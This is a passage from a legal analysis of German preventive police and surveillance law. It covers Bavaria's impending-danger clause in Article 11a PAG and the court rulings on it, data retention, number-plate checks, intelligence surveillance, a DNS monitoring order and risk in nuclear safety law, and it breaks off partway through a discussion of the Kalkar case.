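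If the narrower idea is correct, or if the police know less about the man, the conduct route of Article 11a fits best. His announcement is his own conduct, the attack would be grave enough, and life is on the list. The police must still show that the announcement makes an attack specifically probable in the foreseeable future. A detailed message to a group of armed friends might be enough, but a drunken boast by a man with no weapon and no history of violence would not. The event route is harder to use because announcing an attack is not preparing one, but it becomes available if he starts buying chemicals or watching a building.

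If the conduct route applies, the police can visit and warn him, or forbid him to drive a van. They can also use special powers such as telephone interception if his case meets the conditions for each power. They cannot detain him merely because the danger is impending.

The extremist is an easy case for Bavaria, because the 2016 formula would already allow a statute to authorise covert surveillance of him if the crime he threatens is terrorist. The commission suggested other examples for the police's guidelines, to show officers the line between concrete and impending danger. One was a husband who feels dishonoured, has gone into hiding and has announced that he will kill his wife. The police know the victim and the crime, so there is a good case that the danger is concrete, even though they do not know the day. Another was a bullied pupil who writes online that he will "get everyone" and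 take the teachers too. If the police know nothing else about him, he may only be venting anger, and they would first have to find out more. If he has also asked a classmate for a gun, an impending danger is plausible. The pupil need not have a terrorist aim, so his case, unlike the extremist's, depends on Bavaria's decision to replace terrorist crimes with attacks in the formula.

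## The dispute over impending danger in the courts and in practice

Opponents of Bavaria's new police law (PAG) challenged it in the constitutional courts in Munich and Karlsruhe. The Bavarian court ruled on Article 11a, the general clause for impending danger, on 13 March 2025. The Federal Constitutional Court held a hearing in July 2026 but does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

*Verfassungsmäßigkeit der Eingriffsbefugnis in Art. 11a PAG* (VerfGH München, 2025), a ruling by the Bavarian Constitutional Court (VerfGH), sets out both sides' arguments. The challengers argued that the Federal Constitutional Court had meant its lower threshold only for limited fields such as counter-terrorism, and only for collecting information. They said Bavaria had put it in a general clause that also lets the police intervene, and had worded the clause so loosely that nobody could foresee when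 the police would act.

### A threshold for special fields or for all police work

The 21 people who brought the popular action read the 2016 judgment on the BKA as making concrete danger the rule and anything lower an exception. A general clause applies to all police work, so they thought it was the wrong place for an exception. They also pointed out that preventing terrorist crimes was the only purpose for which the federal judges had accepted a forecast based on a person's conduct alone.

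The Social Democrats added that if the police may act earlier and still keep all their powers, they start to do the same job as the intelligence services. The Greens had complained in parliament of a "Vernachrichtendienstlichung" of the police, roughly their transformation into an intelligence service.

The state government replied that the Federal Constitutional Court itself no longer limited the threshold to terrorism. In its 2020 decision on subscriber data, the Court accepted an identifiable danger as grounds for a fairly mild measure and, on the government's reading, mentioned terrorism only as an example. The government concluded that a legislature may use the threshold for any intrusion, mild or severe, as long as the protected interest is important enough to justify it. According to the official reasons for the 2021 act, the police often cannot tell before an attack whether it will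 be terrorism, and a law limited to terrorism would not cover someone who plans a shooting rampage without any political aim.

The government also said that little had changed. Like Möstl, it argued that the federal judges had narrowed concrete danger and that Bavaria had only filled the resulting gap. The challengers doubted that the federal judges had wanted to redefine concrete danger. They added that if the government was right, the PAG was self-contradictory, because the new clause would mostly cover cases that had always fallen under the old one.

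The government has the better argument on whether the threshold is limited to terrorism, because the 2020 decision allows it in other fields. But that decision dealt with a single measure, a request for customer records, so the judges knew how severe it was and could say how weighty the protected interest had to be. The drafters of a general clause can't specify that weight because they don't know what the police will do under the clause.

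VerfGH München nevertheless accepted the government's main point and held that a legislature may lower the threshold for any preventive power, even in a general clause, if it observes the conditions developed by the federal judges. It gave little weight to the complaint about intelligence services because, under its own 1997 case law, the rule requiring the police and the domestic intelligence service to be organisationally separate does not have constitutional rank.

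### Collecting information and stepping in

The challengers next argued that the 2016 formula lets the police find out more about a possible danger, whereas Article 11a also lets them change the course of events, so an error has different consequences. Traditional police law requires the police to say fairly precisely what harm they expect, and the challengers accepted that a person may have to put up with a measure even if such a forecast turns out to be wrong. The less the police have to say about the harm, the more often they will be wrong and act against somebody who posed no danger. The challengers feared that the police would then choose people by their appearance, origin or religion.

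The government answered that another federal decision, issued in December 2020 on electronic tagging, had settled that the threshold can also apply to measures that restrict what people do. It said Saxony's constitutional court had reached the same conclusion in January 2024. It also argued that the comparison with surveillance supported its own case, because the federal judges had developed the threshold for secret measures that reach deep into private life, while the Bavarian police would typically use Article 11a for open measures of low or medium severity. On this argument, a threshold high enough for a telephone tap must also be high enough for a less severe open measure, such as a conversation on the doorstep.

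This is convincing for the conversation, because the man at the door knows that the police are interested in him and can object or call a lawyer. It is less convincing for a ban on driving vans, which the PAG-Kommission mentioned in 2019. Such a ban doesn't expose anyone's secrets, but it could put a delivery driver out of work. The decision on tagging doesn't fully answer the objection either, because tagging is a specific measure and a legislature can write specific conditions for it.

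VerfGH München dealt with the point under necessity, the third step of the proportionality test. It held that the legislature could go beyond powers to collect information, because it is not obvious that information alone can prevent an attack.

### Whether anyone can foresee what the police may do

A Social Democratic member of the Landtag counted nine indefinite legal terms in the act. The challengers' best example was "preparatory acts", because one can't call something a preparation without knowing what it prepares for. Yet the clause applies when the police don't know how events will unfold, so an officer could treat almost any purchase or journey as a preparation. The phrase "in the foreseeable future" is vague in the same way if nobody can say which event the police foresee. Courts often clarify vague terms by sorting cases into groups, but the challengers thought this would not work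 for a clause meant to cover unusual situations. The Social Democrats also noted that the federal legislature regarded Bavaria's category as largely without clear limits.

The government replied that Article 11a is much more detailed than the traditional general clause. It also cited a 2020 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, on a similarly worded provision in Hesse's police act. The government argued that the ruling showed judges can turn such terms into usable rules.

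VerfGH München agreed, although it applied a strict standard. The vague wording of the traditional clause is constitutional because courts and scholars have clarified it over decades. A newer power that applies before a concrete danger exists carries a high risk of wrong forecasts, so the statute itself must contain terms that limit what the police can do. The court found such terms in Article 11a and explained each one.

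| Phrase in Article 11a | The court's reading |
|---|---|
| "Specific probability" | A probability that rests on facts about the person's own conduct, not on diffuse signs |
| "Preparatory acts" | Acts that come before the actual deed and make it easier or possible |
| "Further specific facts" | Facts that point to a type of event within a foreseeable time and to people whom the police can target |
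| "Foreseeable future" | No fixed period; for terrorist crimes it can be several years |
| "Attack" | Any active human conduct aimed at harming a significant interest, with or without violence |
| "Considerable intensity" | Depends on how the attacker acts, for example on the amount of violence |
| "Considerable effect" | Depends on the harm, such as many victims or lasting damage |

The court's reading of "further specific facts" partly answers another objection. The challengers complained that the federal judges require both a recognisable type of event and recognisable people, while Bavarian law requires only one of these. They overstated the difference, because the 2016 judgment also contains a separate conduct route. But they were right that Bavaria's event route does not mention the people involved, and the court had to add that requirement by interpretation.

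Article 11a applies only to human behaviour, whereas a concrete danger can come from a storm or a loose dog. An attack must also be aimed at causing harm, so the clause does not cover mere neglect of safety, even if the neglect could kill many people.

Other parts of the reading widen the clause. The court followed the Federal Court of Justice in holding that, as the possible harm grows, the required probability falls and the police may look further ahead. The police still need facts about what people have done, however grave the possible harm, and much depends on how seriously officers and judges take this requirement.

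### What Article 11a does not allow

The court first interpreted the clause as an ordinary provision, read together with the rest of the PAG, and then tested it against the Bavarian constitution. On that reading, much of what the critics feared fell outside the clause.

The special powers take precedence over Article 11a, so the police can't use it to get around the conditions on those powers. For example, the police can never detain anyone under Article 11a, because the special provisions on detention require something more than, or different from, an impending danger. The Greens had objected that the clause does not require approval from a judge or senior officer. VerfGH München answered, by the same reasoning, that the police may not use it for measures that need a judge's order elsewhere in the act, such as electronic tagging. The police can still decide on other measures under Article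 11a without such approval.

The clause doesn't allow covert measures. Wherever the PAG permits the police to act covertly, it adds safeguards such as a judge's order, approval by particular officials or written reasons. Article 11a contains none of these, so the court inferred that the legislature had not meant it for covert measures.

The police also cannot rely on impending danger to act against uninvolved third parties. The Landtag did not state that the usual rules on responsible persons apply to impending danger, but the court treated this as an oversight and applied them by analogy. It excluded the emergency power to call on uninvolved people, because that power requires a present danger and an impending danger cannot be a present one.

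### The three limits of March 2025

The court upheld even this reduced clause under the Bavarian constitution only with three limits, which it derived from the principle of proportionality.

The conduct route now covers only terrorist or comparable attacks on the interests that the article lists. According to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, the conduct route needs this restriction to provide a sufficient factual basis for a forecast, but the event route does not. The restriction brings the conduct route close to the 2016 formula, though the word "comparable" leaves room for some attacks that are not terrorist. A pupil who plans to shoot as many people as possible at school would plausibly qualify, because the victims and the fear would resemble those of a terrorist attack. A man who threatens to kill his former wife is a harder case, because the limit would have little effect if every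 threat of murder were comparable to terrorism. But once he has bought a weapon or found out her new address, the police could use the event route, which does not have this limit.

A further limit is that the police may base the gravest intrusions into any fundamental right on Article 11a only in new situations that the legislature has not yet considered, and at most for a transitional period. Under German constitutional law, parliament must decide on such intrusions itself and may not leave them to the police through a general clause. If attackers started to use a method that no special provision covers, the police could respond at once, but the Landtag would then have to write a specific rule. The court's formula does not specify how long the transitional period may last.

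Measures under Article 11a also may not intrude deeply on informational self-determination. VerfGH München reasoned that the more deeply a statute intrudes on this right, the clearer it has to be, and that a general clause can't be clear enough for deep intrusions. The outcome is odd because Bavaria's general clause now can't be used for deep or covert surveillance, even though the threshold was originally meant for such surveillance.

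The following table applies the ruling to the interior minister's example of an extremist who has announced a deadly attack without naming a time or place, on the assumption that the danger is impending but not yet concrete.

| Measure | Possible under Article 11a? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting him and warning him | Yes | Open and fairly mild |
| Forbidding him to drive a van | Probably | Open, but has to be proportionate |
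| Seizing the van | No | Article 25 covers seizure, including in cases of impending danger |
| Detaining him | No | The special provisions require more than an impending danger |
| Making him wear a tag | No | Article 34 applies and requires a judge's order |
| Following him secretly | No | The clause doesn't allow covert measures |
| Ordering a neighbour to let officers use her flat | No | She has nothing to do with the danger |
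| Openly compiling his contacts, purchases and movements into a profile | No | Too deep an intrusion on informational self-determination |

The police may still use several of these measures under the special powers that also refer to an impending danger. The Bavarian court separated the challenges to these powers in December 2024 and continued them as four new cases, so it did not decide in its March 2025 ruling whether the powers are constitutional. The restriction to terrorist or comparable attacks presumably applies to these powers too, since they use the definition of impending danger in Article 11a. The ban on deep intrusions into informational self-determination does not apply to them, because it covers only police action under the general clause.

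### The hearing in Karlsruhe

The First Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court heard the two cases against the PAG (1 BvF 1/18 and 1 BvR 2271/18) on 7 and 8 July 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Darf Bayerns Polizei mehr als das Grundgesetz erlaubt?* (2026) noted that the hearing came shortly before the tenth anniversary of the Munich shooting rampage, the kind of attack that the state government wanted its law to cover.

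The Court's president, Stephan Harbarth, said the challengers alleged violations of many fundamental rights. According to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bayerisches Polizeigesetz in Karlsruhe auf Prüfstand* (2026), impending danger was one of the main subjects. The challengers also contest preventive custody of up to two months in total and a power to use explosives such as hand grenades even when this is highly likely to endanger bystanders. The judges also discussed preventive DNA analysis.

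The challengers filed their cases in 2018, and Rath, who reported from the courtroom, observed that politicians and the Bavarian court had reacted long before the Federal Constitutional Court did. The federal judges could find the 2021 amendments and the Bavarian ruling sufficient and uphold the clause on the narrow reading. They could also decide that the text is still too broad, or that the special powers go too far even if the general clause does not.

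The Federal Constitutional Court had invited outside experts to describe how the police use the act. The RAV, an association of lawyers critical of the police powers, and the Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter (BDK), a trade union of police detectives, gave the court almost opposite accounts.

### What is known about use

The RAV's evidence comes from its July 2026 interviews with lawyers and judges, and from information supplied by Bavaria's administrative courts. Artmann and Schilderoth (2026), in *Stellungnahme des Republikanischen Anwältinnen- und Anwältevereins e. V. als sachkundigen Dritten*, reported that lawyers hardly ever encounter the category of impending danger when advising clients. They knew of two completed urgent proceedings in the administrative courts, one from 2021 and one from 2025. They knew of no case in which the police had used the category to prevent terrorism or organised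 crime. In every case they knew of, a concrete danger had also existed and other powers would have been available. In the 2025 case, for example, the Würzburg regional court had imposed instructions under criminal law on the man concerned, and these were identical in content to the police orders.

The low number of proceedings, two in nine years, is a poor measure of how often the police act. Artmann and Schilderoth themselves explained why few cases reach a court. Most of the people affected have little money and fear the costs, and lawyers seldom take on clients who would need legal aid, because the lawyers often go unpaid if the court refuses it. A police measure is also frequently over before anyone can challenge it. A court will then examine it only if the person can show a special interest, such as a risk that the police will repeat it or a deep intrusion on fundamental rights. A short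 visit by two officers usually involves neither.

Other evidence suggests more frequent use. Local court judges told the RAV that measures based on impending danger were rare but regular. Bavaria's police chiefs had told the PAG-Kommission in 2019 that they used the category often. These accounts can all be true, because lawyers see the cases they are hired for, local judges see the measures that need their approval, and police chiefs also see the warnings and bans that nobody challenges.

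The claim that other powers would have sufficed is more significant than the number of cases. It agrees with the PAG-Kommission's finding that a concrete danger had usually existed in electronic tagging cases without a terrorist background. It also raises a legal problem for the police, because since 2021 Article 11a has applied only if there is no concrete danger. But the claim rests on the RAV's own assessment of an unknown number of cases, and the RAV opposes the clause. Its interviews also could not cover measures that the interviewees never heard about.

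The 2025 case also shows that a narrow reading can fail to reach the people who apply the law. The administrative court in Würzburg decided it on 10 October, almost seven months after the Munich ruling. According to Artmann and Schilderoth, the judges misapplied the limits that the Bavarian court had set, and the courts did not clearly separate the conduct route from the event route in either of the two urgent cases. If judges with time to read the files get this wrong, an officer who has to decide within minutes is unlikely to do better. This is a single unpublished decision, but it supports the complaint that the text of Article 11a should match what the clause now means.

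The RAV also described how mild measures might lead to harsher ones. The police record every contact. If nobody can get a court to review the first contact, the police will regard it as lawful. They may later use it in a forecast about the same person, who is by then "known to the police". The conduct route is especially vulnerable to this because it depends on what officers consider dangerous behaviour. The mechanism is plausible, but the RAV did not document a case of it.

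The detectives' union BDK, however, wants the PAG to remain as it is. In *Bundesverfassungsgericht prüft Polizeiaufgabengesetz Bayern* (2026), it calls the act a modern law that takes account of new forms of crime. Its representative, Axel Eichhorn, gave the judges examples from police work and asked for clear powers that officers can rely on. The union considered some of the challengers' examples unrealistic and reported that interior minister Joachim Herrmann, Möstl and two vice-presidents of police forces had countered them with statistics and actual cases.

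The union's account omits the statistics and cases, so outsiders cannot compare them with the RAV's findings. Its members use these powers, which gives them knowledge that lawyers lack but also an interest in keeping the law in place. Police leaders did present figures, which is some progress on 2019, when the ministries had none for the category as a whole.

The BDK saw the main issue as whether something concrete has to happen before the police can act. This framing is misleading, because a concrete danger exists before any harm occurs, and the police have always been able to intervene at that stage. Press reports can add to the confusion. Rath, for instance, described a concrete danger as one in which harm is imminent, which is closer to the stricter category of present danger. Both descriptions make the gap that Bavaria wanted to fill look larger than it does under the traditional definition.

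Both sides also cite the clause's rare use in support of their position. The government told the Munich court that cautious practice confirmed how small the extension was, while the RAV concluded from its cases that nobody needed the clause. To show a need, the government would have to point to cases in which the police knew too little to establish a concrete danger, no special power applied, and an open measure under Article 11a helped stop an attack. Such cases may exist, and the police may have described some of them in Karlsruhe. They are hard to prove even with good records, because it is difficult to tell whether an attack would have happened without the measure.

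## Surveillance of many people without a specific danger

German law sometimes lets the state collect data on people who have given no cause for it, which lawyers call surveillance without specific grounds (anlasslos). In its 2006 profiling decision, the Federal Constitutional Court held that a general terrorist threat did not justify searching millions of records, but it has allowed several kinds of collection without specific grounds, each under conditions. The danger threshold often applies later, when an authority wants to use the data on a particular person.

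### Collecting from everyone, using data on one person

Suppose a law requires every telephone company to keep records of all calls for six months. The company stores a retired teacher's records with everybody else's, although nobody suspects her of anything. Then the police find her number in the notebook of a man who is preparing an attack, and they ask the company whom she has called. The law can require a concrete danger before the police make this request, which affects her and the people she called, but the storage affects millions of people before anyone has identified a danger.

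As with the counter-terrorism database, each step needs its own justification. Moving the danger threshold to the request is useful because police who learn of a plot often need to know what happened in the weeks before, and they can find out only if somebody kept the data.

This arrangement does not work for every measure. An authority that searches data in transit examines everybody's data from the start. Conditions on later use cannot prevent that search, so the Court also has to limit the search itself.

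### Telephone and internet records

From 2008, a federal law required telephone and internet companies to store their customers' traffic data for six months. The data showed who had called or emailed whom, when, and, for mobile phones, from where. They did not include the content of messages or the websites people visited. Prosecutors, the police and the intelligence services could use the data. More than 34,000 people joined constitutional complaints against the law.

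On 2 March 2010, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void and ordered the companies to delete the data they had collected for the authorities. But it held that a legislature may in principle order such storage. The data stayed with many separate companies rather than in a central state collection, and the companies did not keep content. The judges thought a legislature could justify storage for about six months at most.

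The law failed mainly because it left too much open about security and later use. The condition from this case is that a statute ordering the storage must itself guarantee a very high standard of data security and set strict limits on access. The judges required different grounds for different uses:

| Use of the stored data | Grounds required in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Prosecution | Specific facts that support a suspicion of a serious crime |
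| Averting danger | A concrete danger to life, limb or liberty, to the existence or security of the Federation or a state, or to the general public |
| Intelligence work | The same as for averting danger |
| Naming the customer behind an IP address that the authority already knows | An initial suspicion of a crime, or a concrete danger; no judge's order needed |

The Court also warned against treating the decision as a model for storing other kinds of data. It said that a ban on the state recording everything citizens do in exercising their freedom is part of Germany's constitutional identity. A legislature considering a new duty to store data must therefore take account of existing collections, since a new one may be acceptable on its own but not in addition to many similar ones.

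### Retaining IP addresses in 2026

Germany passed a narrower retention law in 2015, but it had little practical effect. In September 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow states to require general storage of traffic and location data to fight crime. The court was less strict about storing IP addresses, which mainly help identify the customer behind a connection, and German governments have since concentrated on storing those.

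The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung und Weiterentwicklung der Befugnisse* (2026), a federal government bill of 19 June, would require internet providers to store the IP addresses they assign. According to the government, providers now keep them for a few days at most, so investigators who find an address on a criminal website often ask about it too late. The bill excludes the stored addresses from the general power to collect traffic data. Investigators could still ask which customer had a known address at a given time if they needed this to establish the facts of a case. This resembles the last row of the table.

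The bill also provides for a preservation order (Sicherungsanordnung), which even more clearly separates keeping data from using them. If there are sufficient factual indications of a serious enough crime, prosecutors could order a company to preserve the traffic data of people with a personal or spatial connection to the crime. The order could last up to three months, and a court could extend it by up to three more. Investigators could obtain the data only once they met the stricter conditions for collection. The Federal Police would get a similar power for averting dangers.

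The preservation order needs a reason and affects a limited group, while the duty to store IP addresses applies to all customers. Freifunk, a community of volunteer-run wireless networks that opposes the bill, estimates that about 3,000 providers would be affected and reports that the government has at times denied that this is data retention. Whatever it is called, providers would have to store the addresses of people under no suspicion, though the addresses alone reveal far less than the records at issue in 2010. DFN (2026), the legal newsletter of Germany's research network, still described the storage rules as a draft in September 2026.

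### Automatic number-plate checks

Bavaria's police used cameras beside and above roads to read the number plates of passing cars and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. Around 2011 the cameras read about eight million plates a month. After officers removed the misreadings, 500 to 600 matches a month remained, or about one for every 15,000 plates. The computer immediately deleted the plates it did not match to a list.

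In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that an automatic license plate check does not intrude on a driver's rights if it finds no match and the computer deletes the plate at once. The court abandoned this view in December 2018, reasoning that the police deliberately read every plate to find out whether it is on the list, so the check concerns the drivers they let pass as well as the ones they stop. In the judges' view, freedom includes being able to travel without the state recording people's movements or making them show that they have done nothing wrong.

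According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024), which cites the number-plate ruling, there is no intrusion if an authority picks up data incidentally, for purely technical reasons, and deletes them at once without a trace. Quick deletion is therefore not enough if the authority has first checked the data for something it wants to find.

Under the 2018 decision, the police need an objective and sufficiently specific reason for a plate check, but not suspicion against each driver. If a kidnapper has fled in a known car, they may read the plates on the roads he is likely to use, but they may not put cameras at every junction on the chance of finding something. The check must also protect an interest of at least considerable weight. Bavaria's law allowed checks against a danger to any interest the police are generally tasked with protecting, including minor ones,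 so the Court held that part unconstitutional. It accepted much of the remaining scheme and gave the legislature until the end of 2019 to correct most of the defects.

The judges recognised an exception for people who do something risky or control a special source of danger. Their responsibility for the risk can be enough to justify a check. The police may therefore stop drivers at random to see whether they are fit to drive, and inspectors may check businesses under environmental or trade law without suspecting a breach. This exception could matter for technical hazards in general, because the activity itself provides the justification.

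### Listening for dangers from abroad

In strategic surveillance, the Federal Intelligence Service collects large amounts of communications from a cable or satellite link and searches them for terms connected with a type of danger, rather than starting with a suspect. A 1968 law allowed this only to detect an armed attack on Germany. In 1994 parliament added international terrorism, the arms trade and proliferation, drug imports, counterfeiting abroad and money laundering, but for these the service could intercept only wireless communications.

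The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 14 July 1999* (1999) upheld every purpose except counterfeiting, which the judges considered less dangerous than the others. They acknowledged that anyone who made an international call could come under surveillance without having done anything to prompt it, but they did not require a concrete danger, because the service gathers foreign intelligence for the government and does not do police work. The number of communications it intercepted was also fairly small compared with all international traffic.

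The 1999 judgment thus allows the search only for grave dangers that come from abroad. It also required limits on the search and on how the service handles the results. The service had to explain in advance why particular links could provide information about the danger, and it could not target individual lines in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court thought the power would have been disproportionate without that ban. It also objected that the law set no threshold for the service's own analysis of the messages it found, and did not require the service to label the data so that later users would know their source.

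In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) considered the foreign intelligence service's surveillance of communications between foreigners outside Germany. It held that the secrecy of telecommunications protects these people against German authorities too. It allowed the surveillance in principle, although the service needs no specific grounds and little besides the purpose of the surveillance limits its powers. Parliament may also give the service the task of detecting serious international dangers early, provided this does not lead to operational powers. The condition to take from the case is that an authority that searches everyone's communications must not also be able to act against people on what it finds.

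The danger threshold applies again when the service wants to pass information to the police, under much the same conditions as for the domestic intelligence services. The service may report to the federal government without meeting this threshold if the government uses the report only to inform itself and prepare political decisions.

### The 2024 ruling on cyber threats

In 2015 parliament let the Federal Intelligence Service also search international communications for signs of cyberattacks. The provision covers serious cases affecting Germany in which criminals, terrorists or foreign states attack computer systems with malware or similar means. In its order of 8 October 2024, the Court dealt with communications between Germany and other countries.

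The interior ministry orders the surveillance for up to three months at a time. The order lists the search terms, the region and the transmission routes, and the Article 10 Committee (G 10-Kommission), an oversight body outside the courts, must approve it first. Most of the traffic runs through cables, whose operators must divert it to the service or let the service divert it. The service may intercept at most 20 percent of a route's capacity, which could be all the traffic on a cable that is mostly idle. The Court did not decide whether this limit was strict enough because it found the complaint on that point inadmissible.

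Software then removes purely domestic communications, using clues such as country codes, web addresses ending in ".de" and a list of German users' numbers and accounts. According to the government, it removes 96 to 98 percent of them, which would leave two to four million out of every 100 million domestic messages. A computer compares what is left with the search terms and deletes everything that does not match. Staff read only the matches and delete any that turn out to be irrelevant, domestic or intimate.

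The Court considered this a much more serious intrusion than the one it had reviewed in 1999, because people now conduct so much of their lives online. But the public interest had grown as well. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Federal Intelligence Service’s powers to conduct strategic surveillance of international telecommunications* (2024), its summary for the press, explains that a cyberattack on water, energy, transport or health care can be as dangerous as an armed attack. The judges therefore accepted the power in principle but found four defects:

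- The statute did not say clearly how the service must remove domestic communications.
- It did not fully protect the core of private life of people abroad against search terms aimed at it.
- The service had to delete its records of the surveillance so early that people who learned of it later might be unable to challenge it.
- Members of the Article 10 Committee served only part-time, and the law did not ensure that any of them had experience as judges.

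The main condition from this case follows from the last defect. People can rarely challenge secret surveillance themselves, so a professional body must review it in their place, at least as effectively as a court would.

The ruling allows the state to look for a kind of attack before it knows of an attacker or a particular plan, which matters for diffuse technical threats. For example, the service could search for a fragment of code from a known malicious program. Neither way of establishing an identifiable danger would allow this search, because both require a link to particular people.

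Even so, the power has narrow limits. The danger must come from abroad and be important for foreign and security policy. Somebody must be attacking computer systems, so an accident caused by a badly built system would not qualify. The service must remove domestic traffic as far as technically possible and keep checking whether it still needs the data. It may use only search terms suited to finding the danger named in the order. The police could not rely on the ruling to search domestic networks for the same code.

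The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation that brought one of the complaints, had objected to mass interception without concrete suspicion, especially for relatively minor threats to individuals. The Court rejected this objection insofar as it challenged the whole method. But the Court's reasoning depends on the threats being serious, so the argument about water and energy supplies does not justify searching everyone's messages to catch people who steal passwords.

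The Court let the provision continue until 31 December 2026 at the latest, on condition that the service filters out domestic traffic, uses no intimate search terms anywhere and keeps its records available for people who want to challenge the surveillance. Reporter ohne Grenzen, the German section of Reporters Without Borders, accepted that this deadline made a reform necessary. Partly to meet the Court's requirements, parliament passed an amended reform bill on 13 November 2026 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) describes massive opposition to the plans at the first reading in September.

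The reform may create a new constitutional problem. Grosswald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* reports that the cabinet's draft of August 2026 moved the committee's functions to a control council that must approve intrusive measures in advance, which responds to the Court's criticism of the oversight. But the draft also allowed the Federal Intelligence Service and the domestic service to act against threats themselves. The Court accepted searches without specific grounds partly because the Federal Intelligence Service had no such powers. To the extent that the final law grants them, that justification weakens.

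### Forty million customers and one server

In late 2025 a criminal court in Oldenburg tried to have a company search all its customers' internet traffic under an ordinary wiretapping provision. The order concerned the Domain Name System (DNS), which supplies the numerical address a device needs to connect when someone types in a web address or sends an email.

Brüning and Benk (2026), in *DNS-Überwachung*, identify the company as Vodafone. The local court ordered it to monitor and record all domestic DNS queries on its network for one server that investigators linked to a crime, and to hand over the customer data needed to identify the people behind those queries. The first order ran for slightly more than a month, and the court repeated it twice for a month each time. The version served on Vodafone described the suspicion against the accused only in abstract terms. The regional court rejected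 Vodafone's complaint because it thought a provider had to carry out such an order without examining whether it was lawful.

To find the queries for that server, the company would have had to check the queries of about 40 million customers. It estimated that they made five million queries a second, or 12.96 trillion a month. Nobody suspected these customers of anything, and a device may send such a query without its owner's knowledge.

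On 25 November 2025 a three-judge chamber of the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the most recent order until the court rules on the company's constitutional complaint, but for no longer than six months (BVerfG, 2025). It also barred the Oldenburg court from issuing orders with the same content against the company under the same provision during that time.

The chamber did not decide whether the order was unconstitutional. It called the complaint's prospects "at least open" and compared what would happen if its interim decision turned out to be wrong. If it let the surveillance go ahead and the complaint later succeeded, the authorities would already have learned about the contacts of people under no suspicion, and nobody could undo that. The customers could not defend themselves beforehand because the measure was secret, and there were too many of them to notify afterwards. The company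 would also have had considerable work and might have lost its customers' trust.

If the chamber stopped the surveillance and the complaint later failed, investigators would lose some evidence but could still use their usual methods. The justice ministry of Lower Saxony, the state where Oldenburg lies, had chosen not to comment, and the BVerfG saw no sign that the crimes were especially serious or that other methods would be less promising. A case involving an imminent attack on many people could therefore come out differently. The suspension would end by late May 2026 unless the BVerfG renewed it, and the court seems not to have issued a final ruling by early December.

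The Oldenburg order had no second threshold to protect the customers. Under the 2010 model, a company stores the data and an authority must justify each request about a particular person. Under the order, the company would have searched all customers' queries and passed on every match with any customer details it held, including matches from people who had opened a link by mistake. Brüning and Benk see a wider tendency to read new technical methods into old powers in the name of technological openness. Their criticism is convincing in this case, because parliament wrote the wiretapping provision mainly for surveillance of suspects and people connected with them. If a legislature wants companies to search all their customers' traffic, it should at least have to state this explicitly.

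### Whether unused data do harm

Critics of mass storage argue that it deters people from lawful conduct even if no official ever looks at the data. Someone may not call an addiction clinic or a journalist if a record of the call will be kept for months. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this argument in 1999, noting that people who fear surveillance may avoid certain subjects or words, which affects communication in society as a whole. In 2010 it described a diffuse and threatening feeling of being watched.

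The reply is that data do little harm while they stay unused on a company's server. Justice Schluckebier made a version of this argument in his 2010 dissent, stressing that the records stayed with the companies whose services had produced them. The majority had reasoned similarly in March 2008, when it let the storage continue for the time being but restricted what companies could pass to investigators. In its view, the disadvantage for an individual becomes concrete only when somebody retrieves the data. In its 1999 judgment, the court likewise held that the full risk to free communication appears only when the service analyses messages and, above all, shares what it finds.

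It is hard to establish how strong the deterrent effect is, because people who decide not to make a call leave no record of it. The effect also depends on what people believe about surveillance, so a strict threshold for access can reassure only those who know about it and trust the authorities to respect it.

The reply is more convincing for records that an authority can obtain only one person at a time than for searches that examine everyone. It also depends on the access rules continuing to protect the data. Thieves can steal stored data despite the rules, and parliament can later allow access for less serious reasons, when people can no longer change whom they called.

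## Danger, risk and residual risk in technical safety law

German law regulates reactors, chemical plants and genetically modified crops even where harm is possible but not probable enough to count as a danger. Lawyers call this risk precaution (Risikovorsorge).

### Three levels of possible harm

Lawyers commonly sort the possible harms of a technology into three levels, shown here with invented examples from a nuclear power station.

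| Level | State of knowledge | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Harm is sufficiently probable if events run their course | A crack in a cooling pipe is growing | The authority can order a shutdown |
| Risk | Harm is possible, but too improbable or too poorly understood to be a danger | Some studies suggest that the steel becomes brittle after decades of radiation, and others find no effect | The operator must take precautions |
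| Residual risk (Restrisiko) | Harm is conceivable, but practically excluded | A large meteorite hits the reactor | Neighbours have to live with it |

The borders between these levels are not sharp. Marburger (1981) notes that lawyers define both danger and risk by the probability of harm and its possible extent. Under the sliding scale, even a remote possibility of harm can, in exceptional cases, be a danger. He also complains about the many competing terms in nuclear law, where some authors wrote of "Restrisiko" and others insisted on "Risikorest".

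A hazard can also change levels as people learn more about it. If a sample of the reactor's own steel broke in a test, the risk in the table could become a danger. Where deliberate attacks belong has been disputed. In OVG Schleswig (2013), a case before the higher administrative court of Schleswig-Holstein, a man challenged the licence for a nuclear fuel store, arguing that the required precautions had to cover a deliberate plane crash and an attack with armour-piercing weapons. The court annulled the licence.

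### Kalkar and the standard of practical reason

On 18 December 1972 the authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. Fast breeders can produce more nuclear fuel than they use, in the form of plutonium. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. A local court rejected his claim, but the higher administrative court in Münster thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a consequential technology. According to the abstract of *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, the Münster judges considered the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed fast breeders. They referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe.

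The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Act. The judges agreed that parliament itself had to decide whether to allow nuclear power, but found that it had done so, for fast breeders too. They also accepted the Act's open wording. It allowed a licence only if the operator had taken every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The Court compared this with two weaker standards that a legislature can choose:

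- Under "generally recognised technical rules", an authority only has to find out what most practitioners accept, so the law lags behind new developments.
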